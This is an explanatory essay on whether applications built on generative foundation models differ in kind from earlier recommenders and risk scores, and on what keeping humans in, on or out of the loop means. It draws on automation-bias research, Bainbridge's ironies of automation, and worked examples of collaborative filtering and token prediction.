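# Generative foundation models and earlier intelligent applications: what changed, and whether humans stay in the loop

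## What counts as an intelligent application, and what being in the loop means

An intelligent application is software whose behaviour depends on a model learned from data. Examples range from the suggested products in an online shop, which are an old use, to recent assistants that read a customer's email and write the answer. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Charles Lamanna, then a vice-president for business applications at Microsoft, spoke at a summit in Seattle run by the venture capital firm Madrona. According to *Charles Lamanna*, Madrona's write-up of the talk, he expected business software to be built on a few large foundation models, with many cheaper adaptations of them. He also expected the resulting applications to keep humans in the loop by turning to a person when an important decision came up.

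Both expectations raise questions that people still dispute at the end of 2026. One is whether applications built on foundation models differ in kind from earlier recommenders and predictive scores, or only do more of the same, better. The other is whether people will keep making or checking the decisions as these systems spread through work and services. The answers depend on each other, because a change in what a system produces changes what a person has to check.

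In Lamanna's talk, the phrase "humans in the loop" could cover quite different arrangements. His main example was GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion, important or not. An application that refers only important decisions to people handles the rest automatically, so someone has to define beforehand which decisions are important. By May 2025, in Madrona's interview *The End of Biz Apps?*, Lamanna expected AI agents to do most knowledge work, with each worker managing a team of them, and thought business applications of this sort would be the prevalent pattern by 2030. Whether a manager of agents is still in the loop depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

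### An investor's term

S. Somasegar, a managing director at the venture capital firm Madrona, said in SiliconANGLE's *Madrona Venture Group sees wave of startups beginning to fuel deployment* (2024) that the firm coined the phrase "intelligent application" in 2015. This is hard to confirm, because IDC (2016), a market research firm, was already describing a market for intelligent applications in January of that year and noting confusion over what to call them. Either the phrase spread within months or it had more than one origin.

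Early examples of intelligent applications were consumer services. Somasegar and Li's *The Intelligent App Ecosystem (It's not just bots!)* named Google and Bing search, Spotify, Netflix and Amazon's shop. It defined application intelligence as the use of machine learning, on past and live data, to make predictions and decisions that tailor the software to its user. Some software already acted without human approval well before ChatGPT. The Seattle Times' *'Intelligent Apps'* (2016) pointed to algorithms that set airline fares, summoned Uber drivers and placed most stock market trades. When Madrona launched an annual list of leading companies in 2021, its *Announcing the Intelligent Applications Top 40 #IA40* defined an intelligent application as one that delivers recommendations, predictions and inferences that either machines use automatically or a "human in the loop" acts on.

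After ChatGPT's release, Madrona divided intelligent applications into two groups. *Introducing the 2023 Intelligent Applications 40* (2023) called a product "Gen-native" if it was built on one or more foundation models and could generate new content, as the image generator Midjourney and the legal assistant Harvey could. "Gen-enhanced" companies, such as Canva in design and Notion in note-taking, were adding generative features to existing products. Somasegar and Li had earlier made nearly the same distinction between new apps that machine learning made possible and existing apps that it improved. By August 2026, Madrona's emphasis had shifted again. *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026) described its winners as "agentic systems of execution", which complete whole jobs such as resolving a support ticket or reviewing a contract.

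These are investors' terms, made for picking companies. More than 60 venture investors helped choose the 2023 list, and Typeface, a Madrona portfolio company, was among the winners. "Gen-native" and "Gen-enhanced" sort companies by their history, so two products that do the same thing for a user can get different labels. Somasegar has also held since 2016 that every new application will be an intelligent one, and if he is right, the term excludes little. Sorting the software by what it does is more useful.

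### Recommenders, scores, copilots and agents

A *recommender* ranks items from an existing catalogue, such as films, products or news stories, for a given person. A *risk score* is a number that predicts an outcome for one case, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and a person or a fixed rule then acts on it. For both, developers choose what to predict before they train the model, and they know the range of possible outputs from the start.

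A *foundation model* is a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" to describe an unfinished common base on which others build. They wrote that the technology was not new, since deep neural networks and self-supervised learning (in which the answers come from the training data itself, such as a hidden word in a sentence) had existed for decades. They justified the new name by pointing to scale and its effects, which they summed up as emergence and homogenization.

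A *generative application* is software that uses a foundation model to compose new text, code, images or plans. It is a *copilot* if it produces drafts or suggestions that a person accepts, edits or rejects. It is an *agent* if it carries out several steps with tools, such as sending messages or running code, to reach a goal. A single product can act as either. GeekWire's *Beyond the chatbot* recounts that in March 2026 Lamanna told another Seattle audience that an agent had declined 17 meetings for him. The same software would have been a copilot if it had drafted the 17 refusals and waited for him to send them.

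### In, on and out of the loop

The debate over autonomous weapons has long used the loop vocabulary. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both on its own, under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also cautions that where supervision is very limited, a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively one with the human out of it. The same caution applies to office software.

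For ordinary decisions, a person is *in the loop* if they must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. They are *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People are *out of the loop* if no one sees the individual decision before or while it takes effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from one on the loop by whether the process can still produce a decision without them. If it cannot, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop, however routine the sign-off. If it can, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. An older scale of automation treats this difference as one more step, placing a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5 and one that gives the human a limited time to object at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between these levels. This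 seems right, because the process halts if an approver stops paying attention and leaves the desk, but continues if a supervisor does the same.

However, their notion of being on the loop is broad enough to include someone who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and someone who only sets limits before the system starts. Neither can change a decision as it is made. A supervisor who reads on Friday about a payment that went out on Tuesday was out of the loop for that payment, even if they can influence the next one. Company statements can shift between the broad sense and the narrow one. In Mint's *Microsoft launches ‘Autopilot’ AI agent, pitches human control to win enterprise trust*, from November 2026, the Microsoft vice-president Sergey Fayfer said that the company's goal was always to have a human involved. The product was an agent that works round the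 clock within boundaries set by a manager, who can be involved in that sense without seeing any of the agent's actions.

"Human in the loop" also covers three very different jobs. In machine learning it often means *labelling training data*, where a person marks examples for the model to learn from and so influences thousands of later decisions that they don't make themselves. In the weapons debate it means *deciding single cases*, such as whether to fire at a target. In aviation it means *monitoring a running system* and taking over when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to these three fields and argue that all three jobs now fall to the user of an AI agent, who must authorise consequential actions and prevent harm, and whose responses may also be used as training data.

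Lawyers tend to use "human in the loop" to mean the person who decides individual cases. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They adopt this definition because most regulators think that way, but call it misleading because people affect such systems in many other ways. They list nine kinds of role that such a person might fill, including correcting errors, providing accountability, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and adding friction, which means slowing the process down. Someone whose job is to take the blame may do it well without ever catching a mistake, so a rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't specify which role that person should fill.

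### What would make the difference one of kind

Four points of comparison bear on the work of whoever does the checking.

1. **What the system puts out.** It may be a number or a ranking of existing items, or it may be text, code or a plan that did not exist before.
2. **How many tasks one model serves.** Madrona observed that the late-stage companies on its 2022 list had leaned mainly on models they developed themselves for specific tasks. A year later nearly every company on the list used an off-the-shelf foundation model.
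3. **Who specifies the task.** It may be a developer, when training the model, or a user, in a sentence, at the moment of use. Lamanna's talk had a case of the latter. Microsoft could retrain a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3 model for 12 to 24 hours, add some carefully written instructions, and get an engine that turned a typed request into a working procedure. His sample request was to email a person's manager for approval whenever that person submitted a document. The human approval was in the procedure because the user had asked for it.
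4. **Whether the system shows or acts.** Software that set fares and placed trades was acting long before 2022, so action alone does not separate the generations.

A difference on any of these points is one of kind if it changes what a person must do to check the system's output. A change only in how often the system is right is a difference of degree, however large. Suppose a lender replaces its default-risk score with one that errs half as often. The loan officer still checks one number against one file but overrules it less often, so the difference is one of degree. If the lender instead adopts a system that writes a two-page assessment of each borrower, the officer has to find out whether its statements are true and notice what it omits. That is a difference in kind, even if the assessments are better on average than the scores were.

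Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar progression. Overseeing a risk score meant judging whether a single output was correct. For generated text or code, there is often no single correct answer to compare the output with. Agents take intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

People who apply other standards could reach different conclusions. An engineer who asks whether the underlying methods are new can fairly answer no, as Bommasani and colleagues did. An investor might care only whether new companies displace old ones. But a hospital or a shop could not use either standard to determine whether its existing reviewers can still do their work.

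### One refund, three ways

A customer might write to a shop to say that a £40 parcel came nine days late and ask for a refund. The shop could handle the message with any of three systems.

| | Recommender | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it puts out | A ranking of stock replies | A newly written reply | A series of steps that ends in a payment and a message |
| Tasks one model serves | Ranking this shop's replies | Drafting almost any message, and much else | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |
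| Who specifies the task | Developers, in training | The shop or the clerk, in written instructions | The shop, in a written policy with limits |
| Shows or acts | Shows | Shows | Acts |

With the recommender, the clerk sees three replies from the shop's library, picks the one that offers a full refund, sends it, and makes the payment on another screen. Someone at the shop wrote that reply long ago and checked it once for all customers, so the clerk only has to judge whether it fits this one. If the ranking is poor, the clerk scrolls further down. The clerk is in the loop, and is also labelling data if the shop uses the choice in the next round of training.

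The copilot shows the clerk a courteous draft that gives the delivery date, says the shop's policy entitles the customer to a full refund, and promises the money within three working days. Any of these statements could be false, and good prose doesn't show whether they are. The clerk has to open the order record and the policy, compare them with the draft, and consider what the draft leaves out. The clerk is still a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because no reply goes out without a click, but the work required before that click has changed. Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a system from people whose judgment takes shape through it, and a clerk who reads the draft first may well be in the second group. How well people review such drafts in practice has to be tested in experiments.

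The agent reads the message, finds the order, looks up the courier's tracking record, consults the policy, decides how much to refund, instructs the payment system and writes to the customer. The final message can look sensible even if the agent used the wrong order number. To check the refund properly, a person would have to retrace the steps, and by then the refund may already have been paid.

That person's role depends on how the shop sets up the agent. If a clerk must approve every payment before it goes out, the clerk is in the loop. If each payment waits ten minutes in a queue that a supervisor watches and can stop, the supervisor is on the loop. If the agent pays anything under £50 immediately and the supervisor reads a log on Fridays, everyone is out of the loop for this £40 refund. If the agent also refers larger claims to a clerk, the setup is close to what Lamanna described in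 2022, software that leaves the important decisions to people. The £40 refund would still go out without anyone approving it.

The same model could run all of these arrangements. Microsoft's *The shift reshaping enterprise applications* (2026) lists retail refunds among the slow manual processes that companies can rethink with agents, while people supply "intent, oversight, and judgment". When Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an always-on agent for office work, it promised that sensitive actions *can* require human sign-off, within permissions and policies that the user and their organisation set. In the shop's case, someone has to choose the £50 threshold, and for refunds below it, that choice replaces the human check on each payment.

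## Recommenders and risk scores before 2020: how they work and what they left to people

Recommenders began as a way to sort more messages than anyone could read. By early 1994, Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards, had more than 8,000 newsgroups, and over 140,000 people had posted to them in a two-week period. Some newsgroups had a moderator who read every submission and let through only the suitable ones. In Baum and Laux's terms, this moderator was a gate, because no post appeared without the moderator's approval. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) expected that newsgroups would need moderators less if a program combined the ratings of ordinary readers, and that each reader could then in effect have a different moderator.

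So GroupLens was partly a proposal to take a person out of the loop, 28 years before ChatGPT. Risk scores usually left more to people. A lender or a court received a number, and an official still signed the decision. Engineers and psychologists had long studied how effective such human checks on automated systems are, mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

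GroupLens used *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a person will like from other people's opinions and needs no description of the items. Usenet readers rated articles from 1 to 5 after reading them. A server arranged the ratings in a table with a row for each article and a column for each reader. Most cells were empty because nobody read everything, and the server estimated the missing ratings.

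It did this on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a reader called Ken, who has not yet seen an article that Lee rated 2 and Meg rated 5. The server first calculates the correlation between Ken's past ratings and each of theirs, which can range from −1 (opposite tastes) to +1 (the same tastes). It is −0.8 for Lee and +1 for Meg. All three readers have an average rating of 3 on the articles they share. Lee's rating of the new article is one point below that average, which counts in the article's favour because Lee and Ken tend to disagree. It contributes −1 × −0.8, or 0.8. Meg's rating is two points above the average and contributes 2 × 1, or 2. The server divides the sum, 2.8, by the combined size of the two correlations, ignoring their signs, which is 1.8. It adds the result, 1.56, to Ken's average of 3 and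 predicts that Ken would rate the article 4.56.

Ken and Meg had rated only two articles in common, so their perfect correlation means little. A working system needs far more data. Four people who tried an early version at the University of Minnesota found that the predictions became useful only after a start-up period. An article that nobody has rated gets no prediction.

A large shop also can't compare each visitor with every other customer while a page loads. Amazon compared products instead, as Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes. Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York published the method in 2003, when Amazon had already been using it for six years. For each item in a visitor's recent purchases, the system retrieves a list of related items, and items that appear on several lists become candidates for recommendation. Few customers buy any given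 product, so Amazon could update every list daily even with the computers of the early 2000s.

Amazon's researchers had to decide how to measure whether two products were related. Counting what else tent buyers bought would put bestsellers such as bin bags at the top of every list, so the researchers compared probabilities. If 12% of tent buyers also buy a torch, against 2% of all customers, the difference is 10 percentage points. If 31% of tent buyers buy bin bags, against 30% of all customers, the difference is only 1 point, so the torch is more closely related to the tent. This measure had a flaw that took years to find. People who buy any particular item tend to buy a lot of everything, which made unrelated products look related. Recommendations improved greatly when the researchers corrected for how much each customer bought.

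### Matrix factorization and the Netflix Prize

Both of these methods compare people or products directly. *Matrix factorization* instead represents each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes typical vectors of 20 to 100 numbers. Each number in an item's vector records how much of some quality the item has, and the matching number in a user's vector records how much the user likes that quality. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products predicts how far the user's rating will be above or below an average.

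With only two qualities, the calculation fits on two lines. Take a user with the vector (1.2, 0.4), film A with (0.9, 0.1) and film B with (0.2, 1.5):

- Film A: 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.12
- Film B: 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.84

Film A ranks first. Film B has a great deal of the second quality, but this user doesn't care much about it.

The vectors come from trial and error on known ratings. Training looks for the vectors that make the following sum as small as possible:

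Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (size of the user's vector² + size of the item's vector²)

The term with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a few ratings. In the most popular procedure, the program goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts both vectors a little after each error. Suppose the user rates film A 1.5 stars above average, which is 0.38 more than the predicted 1.12. With a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 0.02, the user's vector moves to about (1.23, 0.40) and the film's to about (0.94, 0.12). The prediction for A rises to 1.21, and the prediction for B rises slightly, to 0.85, although the user has never seen B.

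Koren and colleagues found that much of the variation in ratings had nothing to do with matching tastes. Some people rate everything harshly, and some films please almost everyone. In their example, a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people do. If the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, a first estimate for Joe is 3.9, before the model adjusts for his tastes. Such corrections can reverse a ranking. If film A usually gets 0.2 stars less than the average film and film B gets 0.3 more, A's score falls from 1.12 to 0.92 and B's rises from 0.84 to 1.14, which puts B first.

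The method became prominent through a contest. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 anonymous customers and offered $1 million to the first team to improve on the predictions of Netflix's own system by 10%. Netflix measured this by root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings, with extra weight on large misses. Its system had an error of 0.9514 stars, and the prize required 0.8563. A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky reached an improvement of 8.43% in 2007 and, after joining with another team, 9.46% in 2008. Their entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from matrix factorization. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning entry.

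More than 48,000 teams downloaded the data for a Netflix contest to make predicted ratings more accurate by less than a tenth of a star. Customers would still get a list of films, only a better one. Nobody told the models which qualities of films to look for. When Koren and colleagues plotted the first two qualities their model had found, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from mainstream films to quirky independent ones. People worked out these meanings afterwards, and Koren and colleagues note that some qualities have no meaning anyone can state.

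A recommender can fill in the table accurately and still make poor suggestions. In 2014 a team at Amazon used a neural network to recommend films on Prime Video, and it did worse than a list of the most popular rentals of the previous two weeks. The network had learned customers' general tastes, but most people on a given evening want something recent. When the team trained it to predict what customers would watch in the next two weeks, it beat Amazon's older item-to-item method by two to one. The gain came largely from a better choice of what to predict, which people made once for all customers.

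### How a large feed picks what to show

A feed such as YouTube's home page draws on too many items to score each one carefully for each visitor. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage design in which one model selects candidates from the whole collection and another ranks them. The selection reduced millions of videos to a few hundred, according to The Morning Paper's summary of the same title (2016). The models had about a billion adjustable numbers and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

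The selection stage resembles matrix factorization. A neural network turns a person's history into a vector by averaging the vectors of the videos they have watched, doing the same for their searches, and adding facts such as their location. The system then finds the videos with the nearest vectors. Since only a few hundred videos reach the ranking stage, the ranking model can use hundreds of details about each one and about the person's past interactions with similar videos.

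What the ranking model predicts matters more than how it predicts it. YouTube's engineers found that ranking by clicks promoted videos with misleading titles, which people opened and soon abandoned, so they ranked by expected watch time instead.

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes watched per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading clip | 20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Match highlights | 5 | 4 | 0.20 |

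The highlights get more watch time than the misleading clip, even though they get fewer clicks. To predict watch time, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event such as a click. They weighted each clicked showing by the minutes watched and gave each unclicked showing a weight of one. The highlights had 20 minutes of watch time and 95 unclicked showings, so the odds are 20/95, or about 0.21, close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. The approximation works because people click on only a small share of what they see.

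YouTube says it switched to watch time in 2012 and kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%. Later it added surveys that asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. When a company changes its target in this way, it decides for every viewer what counts as a good recommendation.

*Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on social media platforms, gives a commercial reason for such targets. It argues that platforms value engagement (clicks, replies and the like) because it helps them retain users. In experiments, people whose feeds were ranked by predicted engagement returned at substantially higher rates than people with chronological feeds. *A Survey of Foundation Model-Powered Recommender Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes recommenders built on foundation models, but companies ran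 feeds on this scale well before developers began building those.

### Who decided what people saw

YouTube's recommender ranks videos and selects which to suggest without a person deciding, and the viewer then chooses which of them to play. The viewer is therefore in the loop for the choice of a video, but humans are out of the loop for the ranking. If the next video starts automatically unless the viewer stops it, the viewer is only on the loop for that choice.

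Users of a video recommender chose from a list that no person had reviewed. No workforce could have reviewed these lists, because there were billions of videos and each visitor saw a different page. The usual account, in which earlier systems kept humans in the loop and generative ones began to remove them, is therefore only partly true.

People affected the ranking in other ways. YouTube's engineers set the target, and the company employed evaluators to judge the quality of information in channels and videos. The evaluators followed guidelines and could consult medical doctors on health. YouTube trained a model on their judgments and applied it to every video on the site. The evaluators were in the loop only as labellers and did not see the millions of pages they influenced.

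Arguably, nobody needed to review each page, because a bad film suggestion wastes only a few seconds and viewers know their own taste better than any reviewer would. GroupLens relied on readers to judge whether a text was good or respectful, which computers of the time could not do. The program only did the calculations.

A viewer can reject only what the page shows. Resnick and colleagues described a version of this problem in 1994. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, later readers open it and correct the score, but if the first ratings are too low, people who would have liked the article may never see it. The same problem affects attempts to measure how good a recommender is, because readers rate what the system led them to read and might have liked other articles a different system would have shown them. To get around this, Resnick and colleagues planned to ask volunteers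 to read and rate every article in a training set, which isn't feasible for users of a commercial feed with millions of items.

Some harms also appear only across many people. Resnick and colleagues worried that readers who followed their peers' ratings might split into small, isolated tribes, though they thought overlapping groups might prevent it. YouTube's account describes a later case, in which the company began in 2019 to demote what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories that stay just within its rules. After the change, people in the United States spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. Some of that drop was inevitable, since videos that are no longer recommended get fewer views from recommendations. Still, a change at the company, which no viewer approved, decided whether people came across these videos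 on their home pages.

GroupLens had left more of this to its users. The server sent predicted scores to each person's newsreading program, which controlled how they were used. One program kept articles in order of arrival and added a column of grades, while another sorted discussions by their highest predicted score. A program could also hide everything below a threshold. With the column of grades, readers could see a low-rated article and open it anyway, but they couldn't see a hidden one. In later feeds, the company made that choice for everyone, mostly sorting and hiding items.

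### Risk scores and the official who signs

A risk score uses the same kind of statistics but goes to a professional, such as a loan officer. Suppose a lender uses its past loans to derive a formula for default. The formula starts at −3, adds 0.7 for each payment the applicant missed in the past year, and adds 0.6 if the applicant has been in their job for less than a year. An applicant with two missed payments and a new job gets −3 + 1.4 + 0.6 = −1.0. A standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^1.0), turns this into a 27% chance of default. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone above 25%, the loan officer sees the file, the number and a suggestion to refuse.

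A risk score concerns one case and has serious consequences for one person, so an officer gets a chance to object to it. The best argument for involving the officer is that they may know something the formula leaves out. In a famous example from 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a formula predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week should be overruled if he has just broken his leg. But people tend to find such exceptions too often. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of expert judgment with simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well or better. An officer has to overrule the score sometimes to contribute anything, but doing so often may make the decisions worse.

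A signature doesn't show which of these has happened. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia where, given the same risk score, judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The state counted how often judges complied but did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Each sentence looked like an ordinary exercise of judgment, and researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together. The human check failed even though the judges did more than rubber-stamp the score.

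Lumbroso distinguishes approving an output from understanding it. If a system only lets a person approve or reject an output, someone who has understood nothing can still approve it. But a one-word approval can also follow deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. In the loan example, the officer would then be able to say which fact in the file would have changed the decision.

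Some offices applied a fixed rule to the score, and no officer saw the file. The EU's highest court later considered, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, whether a score is itself the decision when a lender merely follows it.

### Ten levels of automation

Research on dividing work between people and machines is much older than these systems. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 of what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". People were better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines at fast, repetitive work and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to give each task to whichever side did it better.

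Many tasks are shared between people and machines, though the list assigns each task to one or the other. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a scale of ten ways to share a decision. Baum and Laux later found a qualitative change between levels 5 and 6 of this scale. The table uses the shorter wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

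| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if the computer's own rules call for it |
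| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale describes a single decision. A recommender seems to belong at level 3 and a risk score with a suggested verdict at level 4, so both look like modest automation. But a feed involves at least two decisions. The viewer's choice of a video is at level 3, while the system's decision to leave out all the other videos is at one of the top levels, because the system makes it alone and doesn't report it.

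Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. With a loan score, the analysis is highly automated, but a person makes the decision and carries it out. Separate levels describe this better than a single level would, and they help locate the problem, which is that the person deciding depends on an analysis that somebody else automated.

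### Why people are poor at watching machines

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the human part of such arrangements tends to go wrong. *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial plants where computers handled routine control and an operator sat by in case of trouble. Designers automated these plants because they thought operators unreliable, but left operators the tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate, which are often the hardest. In practice, people got these leftover tasks instead of the ones they do well, which Fitts's list would have assigned them.

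The leftover job had two parts, monitoring the process and taking over when the automation failed. Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either. Experiments on attention had shown that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Operators who had run the plant by hand could draw on that experience, but their successors would never have had it. A plant whose automation rarely fails may have to spend the most on training its operators, because they get so little practice on the job.

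Another of Bainbridge's points applies to scores. When a designer gives a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or do so faster, the person overseeing it can't check in real time that it decided correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A loan officer who receives a score built from 40 variables can see that 27% is plausible for this applicant but can't tell whether it should have been 15%.

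The argument is weaker for systems that fail often or obviously, since those keep people alert and in practice, and strongest for the best systems. It therefore counts against the hope that better automation will make human checking easier.

Bainbridge argued mainly from case studies and earlier laboratory work on attention. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment on what happens when people have an automated adviser, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simple simulated flight on a computer, keeping the aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges and responding when a reading called for it. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The gauges were always right, but the aid was right only most of the time, and the participants knew that it was not perfect.

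The aid was designed to fail in two ways. On a few events it gave no warning, although a glance at the gauges would have revealed them. Participants without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of these events, and participants with it to only about 59%. Missing such an event is an error of *omission*. On a few other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and participants took it about 65% of the time although the gauges showed that it was wrong. This is an error of *commission*. Both are forms of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong.

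These rates cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they don't measure how often people with an aid make mistakes overall. Suppose a risk score is wrong in 6 cases out of 100 and the person who checks it catches a third of the errors. The final decisions are right 96 times out of 100, which may be better than the person could do alone. But the person signed off on all 100 and corrected only two. We can learn very little about the value of the check from the pair's high accuracy, because that value can be measured only on the cases the machine gets wrong.

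The participants were students with nothing at stake, which might have made them careless, but Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had reported a year earlier that experienced airline pilots made both kinds of error in a flight simulator. The column in The Straits Times reports that students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exit, and that almost 30% of people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. These settings differ too much for a single rate of automation bias to be meaningful, but the tendency appears in enough of them that an employer should expect it in a lending office too.

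The 1999 experiment was an easy test in one respect, because participants could quickly check the correct answer on a gauge in front of them. A loan officer cannot check in advance whether an applicant will default. They find out months or years later, and only for the loans they approved. They never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, much as a viewer never sees the videos that a feed leaves out.

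### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, argued in a 2019 paper that the person who was supposed to make the check can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish wrote, the human may be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

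One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes in the hours that followed, and much of the early blame fell on them. They were formally in charge of the plant, but they were acting on misleading information from the panel.

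A clerk who had the time, information and authority to stop a bad decision, but did nothing, deserves some blame. Elish's argument applies when one of these is missing. For example, a loan officer may have three minutes per file, no way to see how the score was built, and a manager who questions every override. That officer is formally responsible for the decision but has little control over it. The officer's signature can still be useful to the lender, because it gives an unhappy applicant somebody to complain about.

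Around 2020, the common picture of automated decision-making was that a machine narrows the options or scores the case, and a person makes the choice or signs the decision. People did choose from what recommenders showed them, but the picture left out that no person had checked the ranking. With risk scores, a person often did sign the decision, but four decades of research gave reason to think that this approval was a weaker safeguard than it looked. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, soon used that weakness to argue against laws that depend on human oversight.

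Aviation had gone furthest in addressing the problem. Airlines teach pilots how each mode of the automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally to keep up their skills. A lender could similarly have officers judge a sample of files before they see the score, but this would take up some of the time that lenders usually buy scores to save.

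## Foundation models from 2018 to 2022: the case for a difference in kind

In 2018 researchers at Google published BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in sentences. That task has little commercial value, but after a little further training the same model could answer questions or sort reviews into good and bad, and Google later used it to help rank search results. Two years later GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, could attempt a new task from a written request without further training.

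Applications built on such foundation models arguably differ in kind from recommenders and risk scores, starting with what the models learn to predict.

### Predicting the next token

A GPT-type model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. After the text "The parcel arrived nine days", the model might give "late" a probability of 60%, "ago" 15% and "early" 2%, and spread the remaining 23% over all the other tokens.

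If the next token in the training text is "late", the model's error, or *loss*, is −ln(0.60), or 0.51; if it is "early", the loss is −ln(0.02), or 3.91. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *parameters*, to make the actual tokens more probable. The Netflix models learned their vectors from errors in much the same way. Language-model training is self-supervised, meaning that the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label any data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

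The software generates text by picking a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 100-token reply takes 100 runs. If the draw produces "early", the model continues from text in which the parcel came early, and the rest of the reply will probably be consistent with that mistake.

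The quantities that the two sorts of system estimate look alike:

- Recommender: P(click | this person, this item)
- Language model: P(next token | all the text so far)

Recommenders and language models both estimate probabilities learned from records of what people clicked or wrote. The case for a difference in kind is that a recommender uses its estimates to rank items that already exist, while a language model uses its estimates, one after another, to compose a text that may never have existed before.

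### Setting a task in the prompt

Before GPT-3, a team that wanted a language model to do a new task usually *fine-tuned* it, which meant training it further on labelled examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the *prompt*, the text that the model continues.

A shop could write a prompt that asks for the topic of each customer message, followed by three messages with the labels "delivery", "size" and "damage", and then a fourth message with no label. The most likely continuation is a label for the fourth message. If the shop replaces the messages and labels with English sentences and their French translations, the same model translates. Learning a task from the prompt like this, with no change to the model's parameters, is called *in-context learning*. Brown and colleagues call it *zero-shot* if the prompt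 has only an instruction, *one-shot* if it adds one example, and *few-shot* if it adds more, typically 10 to 100.

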